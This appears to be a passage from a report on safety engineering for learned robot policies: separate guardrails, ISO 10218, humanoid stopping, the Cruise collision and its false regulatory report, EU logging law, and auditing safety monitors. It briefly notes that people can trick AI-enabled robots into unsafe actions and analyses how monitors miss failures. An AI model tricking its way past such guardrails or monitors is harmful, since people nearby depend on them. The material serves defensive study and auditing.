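*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) gives an example of a warehouse robot relying on an outdated map. The robot moves at 1.2 metres per second, reacts in 0.25 seconds and brakes at 1.6 m/s². It travels 0.30 metres before it starts braking and 0.45 metres while braking, so with a 0.20-metre margin it needs 0.95 metres of clearance. If a hidden pallet leaves only 0.8 metres of reliable clearance, the robot should not proceed. But if the map still shows an empty aisle, the distance check passes and the robot drives on. The paper, written by the head of a company in this field, argues for a separate check on whether the state estimate is reliable enough to act on.

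Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, run perception and safety rules on two processors in parallel. This can catch a processor fault, but both processors may miss the same person if they run the same detection network on similar images. Parma and colleagues checked the camera's estimate with an added radar sensor, which is less likely to fail in the same conditions as the camera.

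### The argument for separate guardrails

Kim and colleagues argue that safe use of robots built on foundation models, the large pretrained networks behind VLA models, requires separate guardrails. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In homes and other open settings, robots meet hazards that nobody can list in advance, and the most catastrophic ones rarely appear in training data.
2. Training can make a policy safer on average, but it will still sometimes choose an unsafe action. Without an outside check, the robot will execute it.
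3. A check at only one level misses other kinds of hazard. A collision filter cannot recognize that handing over a knife is dangerous in a given context, and a language model that can is too slow to prevent a collision.
4. A check that shares parameters or training data with the policy may share its errors.
5. Safety therefore requires separate modules at several levels, and the policy must have no way around them.

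They propose a *decision gate* that can reject a plan or ask the user for clarification, and an *action gate* that adjusts or blocks motor commands.

The second premise has good support, since the policies in earlier sections failed often when conditions changed. Together, the first three premises make a strong case for more than one kind of outside check. They don't prove that the checks must be separate modules, because one outside system might cover several kinds of hazard. Kim and colleagues argue from examples and earlier research rather than from an experiment that compares designs. The fourth premise also counts against their proposal, because a decision gate would probably use a foundation model trained on much of the same data as the policy. They acknowledge this, and that such a gate may be slow.

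More checks can cause more false stops. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey, notes that overly cautious stops reduce efficiency, and the *RESCUE* results show how quickly unnecessary resets can outweigh the benefits. Kim and colleagues agree that the combined effect of strict gates can be a robot that hardly moves. They suggest that the decision gate allow a risky plan if the action gate can keep enough distance while the robot carries it out.

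Separate modules can also lose context when they pass information to each other. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with the rule "no hot objects near children" rejects the plan, and the robot freezes with the pan in its gripper. If the decision gate instead passes on a region to avoid, the action gate can steer the robot around the child and put the pan down. The region might extend 1 metre around the child for a hot object and 0.3 metres for an ordinary one. But passing on this information makes the modules depend more on each other, so they are harder to test and replace separately.

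Others would rather train safety into the policy. A policy that learns to keep full cups level prevents spills that a distance filter would miss, and a safer policy also triggers fewer interventions. Kim and colleagues agree that training improves typical behaviour but point out that it leaves no barrier when the policy fails. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond alignment*, add that people can trick AI-enabled robots into unsafe actions, and call for layered guardrails. The two approaches can be used together, and the case for an outside check is strongest where one mistake could cause lasting injury.

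### What ISO 10218 requires

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 requires more than 20 *safety functions*, compared with a few in the 2011 edition, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. A safety function is a protective action, such as an emergency stop, together with everything needed to carry it out. The standard sets how reliable each function must be, using either a *performance level* (PL) from a to e, where e is the strictest, or an equivalent safety integrity level (SIL). IBF Solutions, a safety engineering company, lists default levels of PL c for the emergency stop and PL d for the protective stop, which a device such as a light curtain triggers. Designers may choose a different level if a more thorough risk assessment justifies it.

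According to KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, one accepted minimum is SIL 2 with fewer than 4.43 × 10<sup>−7</sup> dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 260 years of continuous operation. Showing this by testing alone would take nearly seven million hours without a dangerous failure. Engineers instead calculate the rate from component failure data, the amount of redundancy and the share of faults that self-tests detect. For a switch that cuts the power, they can start from the number of cycles it is built to survive.

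No such data exist for a neural network. Its errors come mainly from particular inputs rather than from worn parts, and retraining can change which inputs cause them. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes the conflict between flexible learned behaviour and deterministic certification as a core barrier to using VLA models in industry. For a fixed arm, engineers can largely avoid the problem by leaving the policy out of the safety function. A light curtain, a certified controller and a power switch can stop the arm whatever the policy does. This protects people who approach the arm, but it doesn't stop the arm from pouring boiling water in the wrong place. The standard's first part also excludes household robots (ISO, 2025), so it would not apply to the kitchen arm.

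### Robots that fall when the power goes off

A *category 0* stop cuts the power immediately. A *category 1* stop brakes the machine under control and then cuts the power, while a *category 2* stop leaves the power on. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their humanoid's stop to category 1, although category 2 better fits a robot that needs power to stay standing.

They call the problem the *fail-passive gap*. Ordinary machine safety assumes that a machine without power is safe, but a humanoid needs power to keep its balance. In a certified Siemens emergency stop, two power switches together have a dangerous failure rate of about 1.45 × 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour. In the humanoid cell, the balance controller replaces those switches, and nobody has established its failure rate. Everything up to the wireless message can use certified parts, but the robot's response cannot yet be certified.

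Learned monitors may reduce the risk. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) trains a network to predict whether the robot can still stop safely, so that the robot can begin stopping in time. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) reports that a simulated G1 stopped successfully from 96.4% of 179,650 unfamiliar starting states. That is a good result for a learned controller, but about one stop in 28 still failed.

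Some companies use wheeled bases to avoid the problem, while Neura Robotics says its 80-kilogram humanoid is built to collapse onto itself if it can't regain its balance. Mint reported in 2026 that an ISO panel expects to publish a standard on humanoid stability by mid-2028. The draft, ISO/CD 25785-1, covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have legs or wheels. According to ISO's summary, it excludes robots in homes and hazards from dangerous loads such as molten metal.

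## Records that let an outsider audit a deployed robot

A robot with monitors and safety filters will still sometimes break a cup or hurt somebody, and an owner, insurer or regulator then has to find out what happened. A robot is *auditable* if an outsider can establish from records and tests what it did, why it did it and whether its safeguards worked.

Auditability differs from logging, explanation and monitoring. *Logging* means storing data, but a robot can store millions of joint angles and still be impossible to audit because nobody kept the images or noted which policy it was running. An *explanation* of why the robot acted may be false. If a language model in the robot writes "the cup was slippery", an investigator still has to check whether it was. *Monitoring* happens during the rollout, while an audit usually comes later and also examines the monitor.

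### One broken cup

Suppose the kitchen robot knocks a cup off the counter 14 seconds into a rollout. The table uses invented entries to show the records an investigator would want.

| Record | Entry for this rollout | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, joint and force readings on one clock | Gripper closes beside the handle at 12.0 s and pushes the cup from 13.2 s | What did the sensors pick up, and in what order? |
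| Instruction, and any subtask the model wrote | "Put the cup in the sink"; "pick up the cup" | Was the robot attempting the right task? |
| Model and software versions | Policy installed the night before | Had this version passed the tests? |
| Random seed | The number that fixes the noise behind each action chunk | Does the same input give the same movement again? |
| Proposed and executed actions | 0.5 m/s proposed, 0.2 m/s executed | Did the policy choose this movement, or did a filter change it? |
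| Monitor scores and threshold | 0.41 at 12.0 s, 0.63 at 13.0 s; threshold 0.50 | Did the monitor raise an alarm, and how early? |
| Interventions | A person presses stop at 14.5 s | Who or what controlled the arm at each moment? |
| Outcome, entered by a person | Cup falls at 14.0 s and breaks; nobody hurt | What happened in the room? |

The robot was attempting the right task, and the filter only slowed a movement that the policy had chosen. The monitor raised its alarm one second before the cup fell, but the arm kept moving until a person stopped it. So the safeguards failed between the alarm and the brakes, perhaps because the alarm only sent a message to somebody's phone. An investigator who had the scores but not the executed actions would have concluded that the safeguards worked.

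This only works if the clocks agree. If the monitor's clock were 1.5 seconds ahead of the camera's, the log would put the alarm at 14.5 seconds, after the cup had fallen, and an auditor would wrongly blame the monitor for a late alarm.

An investigator can also use the recorded version and seed to replay the recorded images through both that version and the previous one, with the same seed. If the previous version would have closed on the handle, the update probably caused the failure.

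### Tracing a failure to the training data

None of these records shows where the policy learned to close its gripper beside the handle. The most direct test would be to remove one demonstration, retrain the policy, measure its success rate again, and repeat this for every demonstration. That is far too slow. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate the result without retraining, using an *influence function*:

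Ψ(ξ) = −∇*J*<sup>⊤</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇ℓ(ξ)

Here ξ is one demonstration and ℓ(ξ) is the policy's training loss on it. *J* is the policy's average result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as −1. The two gradients measure how the loss and the average result change with the policy's parameters. *H*, the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training loss, accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrain each parameter. If Ψ is positive, giving the demonstration more weight should make the policy succeed more often. Removing it from a set of *n* demonstrations should change *J* by about −Ψ/*n*.

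Nobody can calculate ∇*J* directly, because no formula links the policy's parameters to whether a real cup falls. Agia and colleagues estimate Ψ from recorded rollouts instead:

1. Run the policy and record each rollout's actions and result.
2. Calculate how much each demonstration raised or lowered the probability of those actions.
3. Add up these effects over the rollout, divide by its length, and multiply by 1 for a success or −1 for a failure.
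4. Average over all rollouts.

In this invented example, demonstration A shows a grasp by the handle and demonstration B a grasp by the rim.

| Rollout | Result | Effect of A on its actions | Effect of B on its actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | Success | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 3 | Failure | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 4 | Failure | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Estimated Ψ | | **0.25** | **−0.25** |

Demonstration B mostly encouraged actions that ended in failure. But with 100 demonstrations, removing B alone would raise *J* by only 0.0025, or about an eighth of a percentage point of success rate. The method therefore ranks all the demonstrations and removes a group of the lowest-ranked ones.

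Agia and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm, using 25 rollouts per task to calculate the scores and 25 more to test each retrained policy. In one task, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin and the rest lifted it. They then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which the cameras could not capture, and sliding stopped working. The original policy always slid the bin, so it failed every time. After retraining on the selected demonstrations, it succeeded in 84 to 88% of rollouts.

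Another task was to pull a book from a shelf, straight out if nothing lay on top of it and upwards otherwise. In the training data, a white background usually went with pulling straight out. The policy learned this correlation and often pulled straight out in front of a white background even when another book was on top, causing that book to fall. Removing the demonstrations with the lowest scores raised success from 44% to 84%. Another method, which compared images from failed and successful rollouts, seemed to attribute the failures to the stacked book instead of the background.

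These gains are strong evidence because they come from retraining. The scores alone are weaker evidence because they don't account for how demonstrations interact, and they are noisy when there are few rollouts. In simulation, the ranking settled after 25 to 50 rollouts on two tasks and 50 to 100 on a harder one. On one simulated task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse, so bad data is not always the problem.

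For an audit, the main limitation is that the scores explain a policy's average result, not a single failure such as a broken cup. The second step can be applied to a single rollout, but it shows only which demonstrations made the actions more likely, not whether those actions caused the failure. The calculation also takes about as much computing as training the policy, and it requires the policy's parameters and all its training data, which an outsider would normally have to get from the company under investigation.

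### The Cruise collision

A log records what a robot sensed and computed, and either can be wrong. A robot with the drifted joint sensor described earlier would log the wrong elbow angle. The software's conclusions are even less certain, since it can log "cup grasped" when the gripper is empty. Investigators therefore need the raw sensor data as well as the conclusions.

A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows why outside auditors need a robot's records. A human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi, which ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her along the road. The taxi's operator, Cruise (2024), commissioned two reports and later filed them with a California regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company told officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the car. The car used a learned network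 to predict how people and vehicles would move, though it did not run a VLA model.

| Time after impact | What the car's software concluded or did | What the recordings show |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Detects a collision on the car's side | The front bumper hits the pedestrian |
| 0.23 s | Anti-lock brakes activate | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | Car stops | She is under the car |
| 1.83 s | Car starts to pull over | It drags her at up to 12 km/h |
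| 3.8 s | Traction control activates | Her body is resisting the car's movement |
| 5.8 s | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger a stop | Her legs are visible to a side camera |
| 8.8 s | Car comes to rest | It has dragged her about 6 metres |

Exponent traced the second movement to the false conclusion about a side impact. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side collision triggered a milder response, in which the car pulls over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane but moved anyway because its map mislabelled the lane's edge. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so a log of only component faults would have shown no problem.

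Cruise's first account was also wrong. Shortly after midnight, its communications staff drafted a statement for reporters saying that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the pedestrian. They did not yet know that the car had dragged her, although evidence of it already existed. According to notes from later interviews, one remote assistant saw her land on the hood and heard bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. A contractor at the scene found blood and skin two to three car lengths behind the car. The full 45-second recording from nine cameras was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system did not notify anyone until 6:28. By then, an engineer had worked out what happened from the remote-assistance data and had told colleagues at 3:45.

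More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the morning, but the company's written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that day left it out. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, notes in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the rules called for "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise employees had tried to show the full video in a call that morning, but the dragging did not play and nobody described it. They sent NHTSA the video that afternoon. In a second report about a week later, Cruise said it had nothing to update. It first included the dragging in a report in early November, after California had suspended its driverless permits.

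Cruise admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* adds that NHTSA had already fined the company $1.5 million. The car's records were good enough to correct the first account within hours, but people delayed the correction by not looking at the records or not passing on what they showed.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines in both reports and drew conclusions that Exponent's summary leaves out. Before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the robotaxi sped up from about 9 to 22 km/h while she was crossing in front of it, because it predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman considers this inconsistent with a California rule that drivers must slow down for people in crosswalks.

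Exponent and Koopman also interpret the same braking data differently. She landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, and Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her only by braking by then. It concluded that the collision may not have been avoidable. Koopman stresses that an immediate reaction would have avoided it and that even a later one could have made it less severe. The car sent its first braking command 0.25 seconds before impact. Because these times are public, readers can judge the dispute themselves.

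### A death in one paragraph

Most robot accidents leave a much less detailed public record. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* reproduces a summary of a 2018 death from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. A 63-year-old worker entered a robot cell to adjust a sensor and asked the operator to restart the equipment. The worker watched two full cycles, then stepped into one robot's area during the third. The robot moved down and pushed the worker's head onto a fixture, where a probe pierced the skull.

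The summary is about a hundred words long, whereas the two Cruise reports total nearly 200 pages. It gives the order of events but not the robot's model, its software version, its speed or whether any device should have stopped it when a person came close, so engineers elsewhere could not use it to check whether their own robot has the same fault. OSHA or the employer may hold more detail, but the summary does not show whether they do. The robot was probably repeating a fixed program, so the order of events may be enough to suggest the main lesson, that nobody should be inside a running cell. If a learned policy had controlled the arm, the same summary would not explain why it moved.

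The Machine Record is a public register of incidents with commercial robots, and this entry rests entirely on OSHA's summary. Such a register cannot show how common accidents are, because it doesn't count the hours that robots work without accidents. A register of individual machines would help investigators check whether something in a robot's maintenance history contributed to an accident, which they could not rule out without a lasting identity for each robot. Exponent used the taxi's identification number to check for outstanding recalls. The taxi's maintenance history showed that technicians had recalibrated a front camera on the morning of the crash, but Exponent found nothing in that history that contributed to the collision.

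### What the law requires

The main EU law on robot hardware is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation. It replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, as van der Zwaan (2026) notes, and extends safety requirements to embedded software and AI functions. Its Annex III requires two kinds of log:

- a log of interventions and of the versions of safety software installed after the machine goes on the market, available for five years after each installation;
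- for safety systems whose behaviour can evolve by itself, data on their safety-related decisions, kept for one year.

"Intervention" here seems to mean a change to the machine's software, not a person taking the controls. Both logs exist only to show a national authority, when it makes a reasoned request, that the machine meets the rules. These clauses do not give an injured person the right to see the logs.

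The required logs also cover less than the broken-cup table. If engineers leave the policy out of the safety functions, as they can with a fixed arm, the logs might show that the light curtain worked but not which policy was running or what actions it proposed.

Retraining could also fall outside the rules. The Machinery Regulation defines a "substantial modification" as one the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, so a scheduled policy update may not count, even if it changes how the arm moves. It also defines source code as text in a programming language that humans can understand, which hardly describes billions of network parameters.

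The Machinery Regulation excludes motor vehicles, machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, and household appliances that fall under EU rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. The wording does not make clear whether a kitchen robot would count as such an appliance.

The EU's AI Act has broader logging duties, requiring high-risk systems to record events automatically and companies to keep the logs, generally for at least six months. But a 2026 law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, changed how these duties apply to robots. It amends both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

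Under the original AI Act, a safety component that used AI could have faced both that Act and the Machinery Regulation. The change moves machinery to a different list in the AI Act to end this overlap, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that machinery is now exempt from direct application of the AI Act, but that the European Commission can add requirements for high-risk AI under the Machinery Regulation. A factory arm's logging duties therefore depend on Annex III and on whatever the Commission adds. The AI Act's duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in other products, according to *Artificial Intelligence* by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service.

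The US order that required Cruise's reports applies to crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance, but not to other robots. A 2025 amendment extended the one-day deadline to five days. The order requires a written account of each crash, which can be wrong even when the company has a correct recording, as in Cruise's case.

EU countries also send the Commission data on accidents and known "close calls" involving some categories of machinery, but only every five years. The Commission uses these data to decide which categories need stricter checks, but they are too coarse and infrequent for investigating one robot.

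### Who audits

The company that built the robot has the most data and the strongest reason to interpret them in its own favor. On the night of the crash, Cruise persuaded the police not to impound the car by giving them a copy of a 14-second video. The video ended before the car dragged the pedestrian, and Cruise kept the car and its full recordings.

Exponent called its analysis independent, but Cruise paid for it and supplied the data. Exponent said it could not guarantee that the data were complete. Stanford CIS (2024) points out that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that much of its published analysis is blacked out. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present the most favourable picture possible. Even so, Exponent reported facts that embarrassed Cruise, such as the camera view of the pedestrian's legs.

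An academic like Koopman has no stake in the company but can work only with what it publishes. A regulator can demand more if it knows what to ask for. A sensible arrangement would give a regulator or accident investigator a complete copy of the data soon after a serious incident, before anyone selects clips. The company could also deposit a *hash* of each file with a third party. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. This would expose later editing, but not the existence of a recording whose hash the company never deposited.

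An audit may also need records of how people handled the evidence. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, but could not establish which version of the video Cruise had shown to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Cruise's incident database recorded who had opened it but not who had viewed the photographs of the scene. Koopman also found no mention of a methodical plan for preserving evidence such as the vehicle's configuration and communication logs, beyond downloading the car's data.

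### Recording inside a home

A complete record of a kitchen robot's operation also captures the people in the kitchen, including children and visitors, and any letters on the table. One way to limit this is to store everything on the robot, overwrite it after a few minutes, and save a clip only when an alarm sounds or somebody presses a button. Investigators could then examine the data from the robot's joints first and ask the household for the images only if they need them.

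Short clips can mislead, though. The first clip from the Cruise car lasted three seconds and showed only the collision, and the 14-second clip also ended before the car moved again. A clip has to continue until the robot is at rest and somebody has checked the scene.

Privacy precautions can also slow an investigation. The contractor who photographed the blood trail was told to bring the phone to Cruise's premises instead of posting the images to the usual channel, and believed this was to protect the injured woman's privacy. The images reached the company's database almost five hours after the crash. Restricting who could view them might have protected her equally well without the delay.

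### Auditing the monitor

Saving data only after alarms also discards the failures that the monitor missed. In the earlier example, the monitor caught 30 of the 50 failures in 1,000 rollouts and raised 190 false alarms. An auditor who receives only the 220 rollouts with alarms can see that most alarms were false, but can't calculate the share of failures the monitor caught, because the 20 missed failures are among the 780 deleted rollouts.

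The robot could also save a random sample of the rollouts without alarms. A sample of 100 would contain two or three missed failures on average, but has about a 6% chance of containing none. A larger sample would give a better estimate but intrude more on the household. Recording only the outcome of every rollout, for example by asking the owner whether the cup reached the sink, would intrude much less. It would give the number of missed failures, but not show why the monitor missed them.

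These outcomes have to be judged independently of the monitor. If the monitor's own verdict is recorded as the outcome, its decisions about when to raise an alarm will always appear correct. The record also needs to include the monitor's version and the threshold in force at the time. Recording the threshold matters most for methods like that of Jadhav and colleagues, which adjust it after each success. In Exponent's public report, many details of how the car's software detects and grades collisions are blacked out, so an outsider cannot check whether a different setting would have kept the car still.

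An audit should cover each safeguard separately, because a single verdict on the whole monitoring system would hide which parts failed and which worked. In the Cruise car, the collision detector failed because it placed the pedestrian at the side of the car. The wheel-speed check did not identify a person either, but it stopped the car after about 6 metres of a manoeuvre that could have continued for up to 30.

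Records from normal use may contain too few serious failures to test a monitor. An auditor can stage some, for example by placing a foam cup where the arm will knock it over or by covering a camera halfway through a task. If the monitor catches all of 20 independent staged failures, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 14%. This bound applies only to failures like the staged ones.
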